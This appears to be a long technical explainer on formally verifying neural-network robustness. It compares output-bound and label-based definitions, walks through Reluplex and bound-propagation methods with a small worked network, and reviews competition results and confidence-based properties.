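Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, limit each output's change separately, then assume that the highest output falls by its full limit while every other output rises by its full limit. They call this assumption conservative and also give a tighter version that directly limits the change in the difference between the highest output and each of the others.

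The worked network shows how much this can matter. For δ = 0.7, h1 lies between 0 and 0.7 and h2 between 0 and 0.2. Bounding the outputs separately gives y1 ≥ 2 − 4 × 0.2 = 1.2 and y2 ≤ 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35. These bounds leave open the possibility that y2 overtakes y1. Subtracting the formulas first gives

y1 − y2 = 1 + 0.5·h1 − 4·h2 ≥ 1 − 0.8 = 0.2,

which proves that label 1 wins. The true smallest gap in this ball is 0.55. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) uses the same step, merging the last layer with the comparison between labels before computing the bound. For the outputs g(x) + 1 and g(x), the subtraction cancels g completely and leaves a gap of exactly 1.

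### Is the output check finer?

The output check measures the size of a change, even when the label stays the same. The label check gives the same result for a fall from 96% to 95% as for the ship's fall to 22%, but the worst-case deviation differs between the two.

A network can pass the output check and still change its label, unless ε is at most half the margin. The output check is therefore not "finer" in the sense of showing everything the label check shows.

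Whether the extra detail is useful is partly an empirical question, and Kalita and Singh tested one version of it. They asked how well different scores separate a classifier's correct predictions from its errors. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For predictions with at least 90% confidence, the results were:

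| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| How often the label survives six mild changes | 0.508 |
| The same, averaged with how little the top confidence moves | 0.692 |
| The margin on the unchanged image | 0.773 |

Adding the size of the confidence change turned a useless score into a moderately useful one. The margin did better still and needs one run of the network instead of seven. Among images with similar margins, the size of the change in the outputs was almost no help in identifying wrong predictions (0.515).

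The results were different for deliberate attacks. When the task was to tell clean images from images attacked with changes of up to 2/255, the combined score reached 0.83 and label survival alone reached 0.76. The top confidence reached only 0.37, because the attack made the network very confident in wrong labels. An attacker who knew about the combined score could evade it, but most such attacks failed to change the label.

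These experiments used six fixed input changes rather than the worst change in a ball around the input, so they don't test (δ, ε)-local robustness itself. They suggest that the size of an output change carries information that an unchanged label does not, and that much of this information is already available from the margin.

### Should a rise in confidence count as a failure?

A network can fail the output check even when it responds correctly to a change. If a small change darkens a faint stroke and makes a 7 easier to read, the network's confidence in 7 should rise, but that rise might make it fail the check. The worked network fails at δ = 0.5 when its winning score rises.

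A one-sided check avoids this. The proof of the half-margin theorem requires only that the winner does not fall by ε or more and that no rival rises by ε or more, so limiting just those changes gives the same guarantee. In the worked network with ε = 0.5, the one-sided check passes until δ reaches 5/6 (about 0.833), when y1 can fall by 0.5. It therefore protects the label almost up to the true limit of 0.857, whereas the two-sided check stops at 0.5.

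For softmax confidences, limiting how far the top label's confidence can fall is enough to preserve the label if that confidence stays above 50%, because no other label can then have higher confidence. Casadio and colleagues describe such a check, "strong classification robustness", which requires confidence in the correct label to stay above a threshold such as 52%. Afzal and colleagues allow a lower threshold but separately require the label to stay the same. With a threshold of 30%, the ship fails their check, but a rise in its confidence would not cause a failure.

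However, a one-sided check also accepts the rise from 51% to 91%. Casadio and colleagues treat that rise as an error because a little noise should not increase a network's confidence so much. Whether they are right depends on the change. Darkening a stroke adds evidence for a 7, while random speckle does not, but both changes can have the same L∞ norm.

An unjustified rise in confidence can also be dangerous. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. If noise lifts the confidence from 51% to 91%, the operator may get no warning. A one-sided check could still catch this pair of images, but only if someone uses the 91% image as the seed, so that the change is a fall of 40 points. The two-sided check seems better when people act on the confidence itself, and the one-sided check when they need only the label to be secure.

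### Is the newer definition superior?

Katz and colleagues considered (δ, ε)-local robustness superior to label robustness, mainly because it compares confidence levels and so applies more easily to any input, even one close to a boundary between labels. They added that a single δ and ε might serve for every test point, which would save manual work.

An output check can pass at seeds near a decision boundary where a label check is bound to fail. We can infer little about the label from such a pass, because the margin is so small.

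The output check can miss a change of label, which matters a lot when only the label has any effect. A pilot or autopilot that receives an ACAS Xu advisory doesn't see the five scores. If two scores are almost equal, a tiny input change can switch the advisory from "weak left" to "weak right", and the aircraft turns the other way. The output check would pass because the scores barely move. The network may not be at fault, but anyone assessing the system needs to know that the advisory can reverse.

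Guy Katz himself later used a label-based definition. Levy and Katz count a nearby input as a violation only if the network gives it a different label with confidence at or above a threshold (60% in one of their examples). At that threshold, none of the four imagined digits is a violation, because even in the fall from 85% to 45%, the 9 can have at most 55%.

The output check can guarantee this weaker property even near a boundary. Any label that the network doesn't choose at the seed has at most 50% confidence there, so it would have to gain at least 10 points to reach 60% elsewhere in the ball. If a network passes a check on its softmax confidences with ε = 10 points, the label may still change within the ball, but no input there can receive a different label with 60% confidence or more, whatever the margin.

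Leino and colleagues deal with boundaries differently, by adding an output to the network that means "no label". This output scores highest whenever the leading label is not far enough ahead to be certified. An input like the 51% digit therefore gets no label, and any label the classifier gives is provably stable within the chosen radius.

*A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* notes that most work on verifying neural networks concerns classification robustness, which is what the label check tests. For a classifier, the two checks answer different questions, and the margin determines whether both are necessary. If the margin is at least 2ε, a proof of (δ, ε)-local robustness also proves that the label can't change. If it is smaller, the label needs its own check, based on the differences between outputs.

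## How can a verifier prove the property?

### Turning the property into a search

A complete verifier proves the property by searching for a counterexample with a method that is certain to find one if one exists.

Katz and colleagues set up this search for Reluplex as follows:

1. Run the network once at the seed input and record its outputs. From here on, N(x0) is a list of constants.
2. Treat x as unknown, but require each of its coordinates to be within δ of the seed's.
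3. Write the network as a set of equations that link x to the outputs.
4. Negate the property, by requiring at least one output to differ from its recorded value by ε or more.

Take the worked network from the earlier sections, with h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 0.5), y1 = 2 + h1 − 4·h2 and y2 = 1 + 0.5·h1. At the seed x = 0 the outputs are 2 and 1. For δ = 1 and ε = 0.8, the verifier looks for an x between −1 and 1 that satisfies any one of these:

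y1 ≥ 2.8, y1 ≤ 1.2, y2 ≥ 1.8, y2 ≤ 0.2

The input x = 1 gives y1 = 1, which satisfies the second inequality, so the property fails. For ε = 1.2, the four inequalities become y1 ≥ 3.2, y1 ≤ 0.8, y2 ≥ 2.2 and y2 ≤ −0.2. No x in the ball satisfies any of them, so the property holds.

A network with m outputs can violate the property in 2m ways, because each output can move too far up or too far down. Each kind of violation can be written as a single linear inequality, and separate machines can search in parallel for an input that satisfies each one. Finding any such input disproves the property, so a proof requires all 2m searches to establish that none exists. For ACAS Xu, which has five scores, this takes ten searches, while the label check takes four, one for each rival advisory.

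Current verifiers accept queries in much the same form. VNN-LIB, the competition's standard language, uses a list of alternatives to describe the counterexample to look for. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Daggitt et al., 2026) gave the language the precise syntax and semantics that its first version lacked.

### Splitting on ReLU states

Linear programming can quickly find a point that satisfies a set of linear constraints, or show that none exists. The ReLUs are the only nonlinear part of the query. Once we assume that each ReLU is either active (its output equals its input) or inactive (its output is zero), only linear constraints remain.

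The worked network has two ReLUs and so four combinations of states. For δ = 1 they are:

| h1 | h2 | Possible x | Change in y1 | Change in y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to +0.5 | 0 to +0.25 |
| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | +0.5 to −1 | +0.25 to +0.5 |
| inactive | active | none | – | – |

The largest change in the table is 1, so ω(1) = 1 and the property holds for every ε above 1. A linear program can find the largest change in each row directly. Reluplex builds on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, but leaves out the phase that optimises and only looks for a point that satisfies the constraints. It therefore needs a value of ε and checks whether the property holds for that value.

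A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs of an ACAS Xu network. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It first solves only the linear constraints, ignoring the ReLU rule. If the solution breaks the rule at some ReLU, Reluplex adjusts the values there. Only after five such repairs to the same ReLU does it split, treating the two states as separate cases.

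The verifier also uses the equations to compute bounds on each ReLU's input. If that input can't be negative anywhere in the region, the ReLU is active throughout and needs no split. This is why a small ball helps so much. In the worked network with δ = 0.4, the input to the second ReLU is x − 0.5, which lies between −0.9 and −0.1. That ReLU is inactive across the whole ball and needs no split either, so only two cases are left.

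Each split adds a constraint, which tightens the limits on other ReLUs and often fixes them too. *Reluplex* (Katz et al.) reports that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to fix all the others. When the limits contradict each other, the solver traces the contradiction to the split that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits caused the contradiction, the solver can undo the last three at once.

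The same paper shows how much this matters for questions about output size. Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight queries, each about whether one ACAS Xu output could reach a given constant, the same form as one of the 2m alternatives. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. Its logs showed that it was fast when it didn't need to split and timed out whenever it did. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the experiment tested how well the solvers find violations, not how well they prove that none exist.

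### The 2017 experiment on ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tried the new property on one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They chose five arbitrary seed inputs, fixed δ at 0.018 and tested three values of ε at each seed. They ran every test once sequentially and once on five machines. The times below are in seconds, with the sequential time first.

| Seed input | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
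| Point 1 | fails (5 / 5) | fails (7,548 / 785) | holds (38,161 / 9,145) |
| Point 2 | holds (1,272 / 277) | holds (989 / 248) | holds (747 / 191) |
| Point 3 | holds (460 / 103) | holds (480 / 134) | holds (400 / 93) |
| Point 4 | fails (17 / 17) | holds (774 / 249) | holds (512 / 132) |
| Point 5 | holds (1,479 / 333) | holds (1,115 / 259) | holds (934 / 230) |

In the table, ω(0.018) is between 0.02 and 0.03 at point 1, as already noted, between 0.01 and 0.02 at point 4, and below 0.01 at points 2, 3 and 5. The later runs at points 2, 3 and 5 therefore provided timings but no new information about the network.

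Four more runs at point 1 would locate ω(0.018) to within 0.001, but they could be very slow. Reluplex needed 5 seconds to refute the property there for ε = 0.01 and 38,161 seconds (10.6 hours) to prove it for ε = 0.03. That one proof took about 70% of the sequential time for all fifteen tests. Reluplex can stop as soon as it finds one bad input, but to prove the property it has to rule out every input in the ball. The refutation at ε = 0.02 took over two hours, probably because few inputs in the ball move an output that far. We should expect a test to be hardest when ε is close to ω(δ), where the answer is also most informative.

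The five machines, which presumably took one output each, made the proofs 3.1 to 4.6 times faster. A proof isn't complete until the slowest output is finished, so the speedup can't be much above five. The refutation at point 1 for ε = 0.02 was 9.6 times faster because the parallel run could stop as soon as any machine found a violation. A sequential run may have to finish several long proofs about other outputs first.

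Sharing work between runs could have saved more time. If a ReLU is fixed throughout a ball, it is fixed for every output and every ε tested on that ball. Katz and colleagues proposed passing such conclusions from one run to another, but warned that they may not hold in a different region.

The output check seems to have taken longer than the label check. The label proofs in the *Reluplex* paper took at most 656 seconds even at the larger radius of 0.025, while the output proofs at δ = 0.018 took 400 to 1,479 seconds at four of the points and far longer at point 1. The comparison is rough because Katz and colleagues don't say whether the two experiments used the same seeds.

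### Bounding the outputs instead

Many verifiers calculate limits on each output over the whole ball instead of searching for a violation. The simplest way to do this is interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value through the network one layer at a time. In the worked network with δ = 1:

- x is between −1 and 1, so h1 is between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 is between −1.5 and 0.5, so h2 is between 0 and 0.5.
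- y1 is at least 2 + 0 − 4 × 0.5 = 0 and at most 2 + 1 − 0 = 3.
- y2 is between 1 and 1.5.

The output y1 is 2 at the seed, so these limits allow it to move by up to 2. Its true range is 1 to 2.5, so its worst-case deviation is 1. Interval arithmetic overestimates because it treats h1 and h2 as independent. y1 could reach 0 only if h1 were 0 while h2 was 0.5, but h1 is 0 only when x is at most 0, and h2 is 0.5 only when x is 1.

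More precise methods keep track of how each value depends on the input. A zonotope, as *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it, is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and moving along each of several fixed directions by any multiple between −1 and 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the step for other layers, which replaces the function with a straight line and covers the error with an interval. Each ReLU that isn't fixed therefore adds a new direction. With a standard choice of lines, the worked network gives

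y1 = 2 − 0.5x + 0.25e − 0.75e′,

where x, e and e′ each range from −1 to 1. That puts y1 between 0.5 and 3.5, so it can move by at most 1.5.

Linear bound propagation uses separate lines above and below each ReLU. If a ReLU's input a lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λ·a ≤ ReLU(a) ≤ u·(a − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ between 0 and 1. For a lower limit on y1 we need a line below h1 and a line above h2. Taking λ = 1 gives h1 ≥ x, and the formula on the right gives h2 ≤ 0.25·(x + 1). Then

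y1 ≥ 2 + x − (x + 1) = 1,

which is the true minimum. With λ = 0 the same calculation gives only y1 ≥ 1 − x, which can be as low as 0, no better than interval arithmetic. The choice of slope therefore matters a lot. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, tunes its slopes automatically by gradient ascent. For the upper limit the best slope for h2 is 1/8, which gives y1 ≤ 2.75.

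| Method | Range for y1 | Limit on ω(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 to 3 | 2 |
| Zonotope | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds with the best slopes | 1 to 2.75 | 1 |
| True values | 1 to 2.5 | 1 |

None of these calculations uses ε, so the same limits can be checked against many tolerances, whereas Reluplex needed a new run for each ε. Interval arithmetic proves the property for every ε above 2, and running the network at x = 1 shows that it fails for every ε up to 1. The linear bounds settle the remaining tolerances, those above 1 and up to 2. The limits also apply to any smaller ball around the same seed, and because each output has its own range, each can have its own tolerance.

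In a large network the limits are rarely exact. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, warns that such methods can fail to prove true properties because they overestimate so much, although they work well in practice. Limiting the number of directions in a zonotope saves time but loses precision. The book also shows that a network can always be approximated by another on which interval arithmetic is nearly exact. This result offers little practical help because building the second network would probably take exponential effort.

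If the limits are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately, a method called branch and bound. In the worked example, cutting the ball at x = 0, 0.5 and 0.75 lowers the interval arithmetic limit from 2 to 1.25. That is enough to prove the property for ε = 1.3, but ε = 1.1 needs more cuts, so the amount of computation depends on ε again once splitting begins.

The 2026 competition included SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that tries an attack, then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, and never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. The best tools, which do split, proved all 139.

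### Why neither check is easier in the worst case

Wurm shows that for ReLU networks and the L∞ norm, the output check and the label check are both co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate lists the state of each ReLU and the output that moves too far, and linear programming then confirms that a suitable input exists. The certificate leaves out the input itself because writing it exactly might take too many digits. A co-NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP, so no algorithm can solve all cases in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

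The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Wurm also shows that both checks take polynomial time for networks without them, since each alternative is a single linear program. The same is true of a ReLU network on a ball small enough that each ReLU is either active throughout the ball or inactive throughout it.

ReLUs make the problem hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The puzzle has n clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the goal is to set each letter to true or false so that every clause is true. Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input per letter. The network turns each input into two numbers, one for the letter and one for its negation, and at least one of the two is always zero. For each clause, it adds the three relevant numbers and caps the sum at 1. Its output is the total of these capped sums.

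When every input is ½, the output is 0. If the puzzle has a solution, some set of inputs between 0 and 1 raises the output to n. Otherwise, at least one clause always contributes zero and the output never exceeds n − 1. A verifier that checks this network at the seed (½, …, ½) with δ = ½ and ε = n − ½ therefore determines whether the puzzle has a solution. Wurm uses the network for related properties, but it also works for (δ, ε)-local robustness.

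Wurm also gives a practical way to convert the output check into a label check. Replace the network's m outputs with 2m + 1 new ones:

- Nᵢ(x) − Nᵢ(x0) for each output i,
- Nᵢ(x0) − Nᵢ(x) for each output i,
- the constant ε.

At the seed, all the differences are zero, so the constant is the highest output and determines the label. It stays the highest throughout the ball exactly when no output of the original network moves by ε or more. The new network is therefore label-robust at the seed if and only if the original is (δ, ε)-locally robust there, provided a tie counts as a failure.

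For the worked network, the new outputs are y1 − 2, 2 − y1, y2 − 1, 1 − y2 and ε. At x = 1 they equal −1, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and ε. With ε = 1.2 the constant output is the largest, but with ε = 0.8 the second output is larger, which matches the earlier results.

In his proof, Wurm computes N(x0) with a second copy of the network whose input is fixed at the seed. In practice, we can run the network once and write the results into the biases of the last layer. If that layer has no ReLUs, as in most networks, the conversion adds no ReLUs. An ACAS Xu network would have 11 outputs instead of 5 and the same 300 ReLUs. Any verifier that accepts label checks could then test the output property.

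The conversion in the other direction starts with a label j that we want to prove scores highest. Wurm adds a layer that computes ReLU(Nᵢ(x) − Nⱼ(x)) for every other label i, then sums the results. The sum is zero wherever j has the highest score or ties for it, and positive everywhere else. If the sum is zero at the seed, the label check becomes an output check with a tolerance of zero. The definition must then allow a change equal to the tolerance, because no change can be less than zero. Wurm's printed definition uses a strict inequality (<), but his proofs use a non-strict one (≤).

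These results concern the worst case over all networks, so one check may still take longer than the other on a given network, as the times for ACAS Xu suggest.

### What verifiers can handle now

Verification has become much faster since 2017. One hand-written rule for ACAS Xu requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed number when the intruder is distant and much slower. Like each alternative in the output check, this rule limits a single raw score, but it covers a much larger region than a small ball. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, averaging about 2.7 hours per network, and timed out on the other four. In 2026, three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem in the competition, including this rule on all 45 networks, within the 116-second limit. One of them, PyRAT, took less than three seconds on each of the first 36 problems. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since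 these tools ran on machines with graphics processors.

The annual competition is the best public record of what verifiers can do. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, and the 2026 event had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Several of the 2026 benchmarks limit numerical outputs instead of labels:

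| Benchmark | What the network outputs | Inputs | Parameters | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL | remaining life of an aircraft part | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| NN4Sys | predictions for databases and video streaming | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 of 194 |
| LinearizeNN | steering for a taxiing aircraft | 4 | 203,000 | 60 of 60 |
| TLL Verify Bench | one number from a synthetic network | 2 | 17,000–67 million | 32 of 32 |
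| cGAN | distance to a car in a generated image | 5 | 500,000–68 million | 20 of 21 |
| ml4acopf | violations of power-grid limits | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |

These all test whether an output stays within a numerical limit over a region of inputs, though not all of them are robustness checks. The number of parameters seems to matter less than the number of inputs that can vary. The largest networks in the table have between one and a few hundred inputs, and the robustness problems in Collins RUL change only 2 to 16 inputs at a time.

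Image classifiers are harder to verify because every pixel can change at once, and Ladner and colleagues describe no benchmark that limits all of a classifier's logits. Their label-robustness results give a rough idea of what is feasible. The best tool solved 160 of 200 problems on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 178 of 200 on TinyImageNet (larger ones in 200 classes). Both sets exclude images that simple linear bounds can prove robust. α,β-CROWN also solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, a classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those problems allow only one pixel to change.

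On two small vision transformers, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 problems, while another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. ACT's result warrants caution because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, which makes false proofs hard to detect. ACT also had ten wrong or unsupported results elsewhere in the competition.

Wurm's conversion would let these tools run an output check on the same classifiers. The check's success rate would depend on ε. A large ε may need only rough limits, but an ε close to the true deviation could need far more splitting than the label check. The number of alternatives also grows with the number of labels. For TinyImageNet, the output check has 400 alternatives, compared with 199 for the label check.

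Rounding errors matter when an output moves by almost exactly ε. The verifier and the deployed software may add numbers in different orders and get slightly different outputs, even at the seed. Since 2026 the competition has accepted a counterexample as full proof of a violation only if it meets the stated limits exactly when run in a fixed reference program. If the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. An error of 0.0001 is 1% of the smallest tolerance in the 2017 experiment, so a proof with a very small margin may not hold for the deployed software.

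Verifiers still mostly cannot prove this property for large language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and 50,257 logits, one for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). Calculating how every logit responds to the input was impractical, so the method does this directly only for the 20 highest. It encloses those logits in a zonotope and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. At a radius of 0.002 and with a factor of 1.5, it certified the predicted next token for 54% of 50 samples, but testing showed that some certificates were false. With a factor of 2, 450 tests on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no false certificates, but the share of samples certified fell to 40%. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, these certificates are strong evidence but not proofs.

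## How is the property checked when the output is a softmax confidence?

The verifiers described so far limit raw scores, which takes only linear inequalities. A softmax confidence is harder to limit because it isn't a linear function of the scores. With m labels and scores y₁ to yₘ, the confidence in label t, as a percentage, is

Conf_t = 100 · e^(y_t) / (e^(y₁) + … + e^(yₘ)).

Softmax uses exponentials, which a linear program cannot contain. So even after a verifier has fixed the state of every ReLU, it can't pass a condition like "confidence below 80%" to a linear solver. Afzal and colleagues replace each condition on a confidence with a stricter linear condition on the scores. If the network meets the stricter condition, it also meets the original one.

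### The smoothness property

Let w be the label that the network predicts at the seed input x0. The network is smooth at x0, in Afzal and colleagues' sense, if

for every x: ‖x − x0‖ ≤ δ ⇒ |Conf_w(x) − Conf_w(x0)| < ε,

where ε is in percentage points. Unlike (δ, ε)-local robustness, this limits only one output.

Limiting the change in one label's confidence also limits the other labels, but how tightly depends on the seed's confidence. Confidences sum to 100%, so if the seed's confidence is C%, the other labels together stay below 100 − C + ε percent anywhere in the ball. With C = 96 and ε = 10, no other label can reach 14%. With C = 51 and the same ε, another label could rise from almost nothing to nearly 59%.

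The method can handle more than one label. It accepts any "and/or" combination of limits on confidences and linear conditions on scores, so it could check limits on all ten confidences of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The experiments cover only the one-label version.

### Replacing a confidence with a lead

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^(y_t) gives

100 / Conf_t = 1 + the sum of e^(yᵢ − y_t) over every other label i.

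Let g be label t's lead, meaning its score minus the highest score among the other labels. The lead is negative if t is behind. The largest term in the sum is e^(−g), and there are m − 1 terms, so

1 + e^(−g) ≤ 100 / Conf_t ≤ 1 + (m − 1) · e^(−g).

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, had already used equivalent bounds to verify global robustness. Afzal and colleagues turn them into two replacements:

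- **Confidence below b.** It is enough for the left-hand side to exceed 100/b, which means g < −ln(100/b − 1).
- **Confidence above b.** It is enough for the right-hand side to be less than 100/b, which means g > ln(m − 1) − ln(100/b − 1).

With ten labels, "below 80%" becomes a lead under 1.386, and "above 60%" becomes a lead over 2.603. Both conditions are linear. The first means that at least one other score is greater than y_t − 1.386, and the second means that every other score is less than y_t − 2.603.

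With two labels, the sum has only one term and both replacements are exact. With more labels, they are stricter than necessary because the lead doesn't depend on how many rivals are close behind. With ten labels, a lead of 1.386 gives a confidence of 30.8% if all nine rivals are tied, but almost 80% if one rival is far ahead of the rest.

### When the two limits contradict each other

Suppose the seed's confidence is 70% and the tolerance is 10 points. Smoothness then requires the confidence to stay between 60% and 80%. After the replacements, the lead must be over 2.603 and under 1.386, which is impossible. Every input therefore counts as a violation, including the seed itself, so the method can't prove smoothness for this seed even with an input radius of zero.

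The table shows three ways in which a seed could have 70% confidence. None satisfies both limits.

| Runner-up's confidence | Lead | Under 1.386? | Over 2.603? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (all the rest) | 0.847 | yes | no |
| 10% | 1.946 | no | no |
| 3.3% (nine equal rivals) | 3.045 | no | yes |

This contradiction comes from a calculation based on the paper's two claims. Afzal and colleagues' appendix discusses how loose a single replacement can be, but not what happens when the two conflict. The paper's first version, *Verifying rich robustness properties for neural networks* (Afzal, Akshay and Gupta, 2025), includes a theorem about how large a reported violation must be. For this seed, the theorem guarantees only that the confidence is at least 30.8% or at most 93.1%, which is true of any confidence.

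With ten labels and a tolerance of 10 points, the limits conflict for every seed confidence between about 13% and 87%. At a tolerance of 25 points they conflict only when the seed confidence is exactly 50%, and at larger tolerances they never conflict. More labels make the problem worse. With 1,000 labels, the limits conflict at a seed confidence of 50% for any tolerance up to about 47 points.

The seed can also fail when the limits are compatible. If its confidence plus the tolerance is 50% or less, the "below" replacement requires a negative lead, but the seed's lead can't be negative because its predicted label has the highest score by definition.

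A proof from this method is still valid, because the replacements can only make the check too strict. Running the network once and applying the exact softmax formula shows whether a reported violation is real. If it isn't, the property remains unproved. One alternative would be to bound each difference yᵢ − y_w over the ball and put those bounds into the exact formula. The seed would then always pass at radius zero, but the bounds would loosen as the ball grew.

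### Reducing the condition to one output

Smoothness is violated if the label leads *every* rival by too much or leads *some* rival by too little, so the condition mixes "and" with "or". The competition's standard format allows such mixtures, but most verifiers work best with conditions joined only by "and" or only by "or". Afzal and colleagues end the network with extra ReLU layers that calculate whether the condition holds, so the verifier's code doesn't need to change.

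The sum ReLU(L₁) + … + ReLU(Lₖ) represents "and", since it is zero exactly when the conditions L₁ ≤ 0, …, Lₖ ≤ 0 all hold. The same kind of sum can represent "or", since it is positive when at least one Lᵢ is positive. Zero means "true" for "and" but "false" for "or", so one layer's result can't be used directly as input to the other. Before adding the next layer, the method subtracts each result from a small constant, set by a parameter η, which turns low values into high ones.

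For example, if a network has three labels, the seed confidence is 60% and the tolerance is 20 points, the label's lead must stay between 0.288 and 1.386. Layer 1 tests whether the label leads both rivals by at least 1.386. Layer 2 combines that result with a test of whether the label leads either rival by 0.288 or less. With η = 0.1, a final output of 0.1 or more signals a violation.

| Leads over the two rivals | Layer 1 | Final output | Violation signalled? | True confidence |
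|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.436 | 0 | no | 66.5% |
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.2 | yes | 90.9% |
| 1.5 and 2 | 0 | 0.2 | yes | 73.6% |
| 0.1 and 2 | 1.336 | 0.288 | yes | 49.0% |

The last two rows are false alarms, since both confidences are between 40% and 80%. The softmax replacements cause these false alarms, not the added layers. Afzal and colleagues prove that the layers' error on each linear condition is at most 2η, and they set η to 0.0001 in their experiments. For a ten-label classifier, the smoothness condition adds only 19 ReLUs.

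### Results on competition benchmarks

The evaluation covers 8,870 benchmarks, each pairing a network with a property. They come from 458 label-robustness problems in earlier verification competitions, so most are presumably the same problems with different properties and thresholds. The networks range from one with 512 ReLUs to VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters.

Afzal and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with Marabou, a constraint-based verifier that succeeded Reluplex. Marabou can also take the compound conditions directly, so the effect of the added layers can be tested separately from the choice of verifier. Marabou performed better with the layers than without them, and α,β-CROWN with the layers did better still. They compared the verifiers only on the small MNIST networks because Marabou ran out of memory on many of the others.

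They tested smoothness with tolerances of 10, 25 and 40 points, and they graph the timeout rates without giving exact percentages. Timeouts rose slightly as the tolerance grew, and they describe the rates on the larger datasets as relatively low. They attribute the rise to violations being easier to find when the tolerance is small. Contradictory limits may also reduce timeouts at small tolerances, because a search can end immediately if every input counts as a violation. The average seed confidence across the benchmarks was 57.5%, well inside the range where a tolerance of 10 points is contradictory for ten labels.

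Almost 99% of the problems on MNIST and on GTSRB, a set of German road signs, failed smoothness. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the networks are highly unsmooth. Their conclusion is convincing for GTSRB, where every seed had 100% confidence. One network reclassified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after each pixel value changed by at most 5/255.

The MNIST result is probably an artefact of the method. The paper gives confidences for two MNIST seeds, 23.56% and 23.18%. Adding a tolerance of 10 or 25 points leaves both below 50%, so the seeds themselves fail. With a tolerance of 40 points, the lead must be below about 0.55. A seed at 23.2% has a lead of 1 if the other nine classes have equal confidence, so it fails too.

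Softmax gives a confidence of 23.2% when one score is 1 and the other nine are 0, which suggests that these networks' scores already resemble probabilities. If the scores stayed between 0 and 1, the confidence could not exceed 23.2%, so it could not change by 25 points.

VGG-16, the network with 138 million parameters, accounts for only 18 of the original problems, and α,β-CROWN timed out on 11 of those even for ordinary label robustness. The appendix breaks down the smoothness results only for the other three datasets.

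### Relaxed and strong robustness

Afzal and colleagues use the same method for two other properties. One is relaxed robustness, which allows label changes made with low confidence. Every input in the ball must either keep the seed's label or have a top confidence below a chosen threshold.

They present this property as new, but Levy and Katz had defined the same condition in 2021. Levy and Katz call an input that violates it "distinctly adversarial", and a network with no such input in the ball "(ε, δ)-distinctly-locally-robust". Unlike in (δ, ε)-local robustness, δ here is the confidence threshold and ε is the input radius.

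Strong robustness is a one-sided check that uses two confidence thresholds. If the seed's confidence is at least the higher threshold, every input in the ball must keep the seed's label with confidence above the lower threshold. Seeds below the higher threshold pass automatically.

The table shows each property applied to one altered version of each of four images. It uses a threshold of 80% for relaxed robustness, thresholds of 57.5% and 30% for strong robustness, and a tolerance of 40 points for smoothness.

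| Seed → altered image | Relaxed | Strong | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 96.17% → ship 22.21% | not violated | violated | violated |
| Horse 85.64% → deer 24.13% | not violated | violated | violated |
| Truck 51.04% → truck 96.57% | not violated | not violated | violated |
| 80 km/h sign 100% → 120 km/h sign 99.99% | violated | violated | violated |

*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026) proves that strong robustness implies label robustness when the seed's confidence is above the first threshold, and that label robustness implies relaxed robustness. Smoothness isn't part of this ordering, but it implies label robustness when the seed's confidence minus the tolerance is at least 50%.

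Each of these two properties needs only one limit on confidence, so neither has the contradiction found in smoothness. Both still use the loose replacements, however. With ten labels and a relaxed threshold of 80%, a reported violation might have only 30.8% confidence. For strong robustness with a lower threshold of 30%, a seed with 60% confidence and a runner-up at 30% fails even when unchanged, because its logit lead over the runner-up is 0.69 and the replacement requires more than 1.35.

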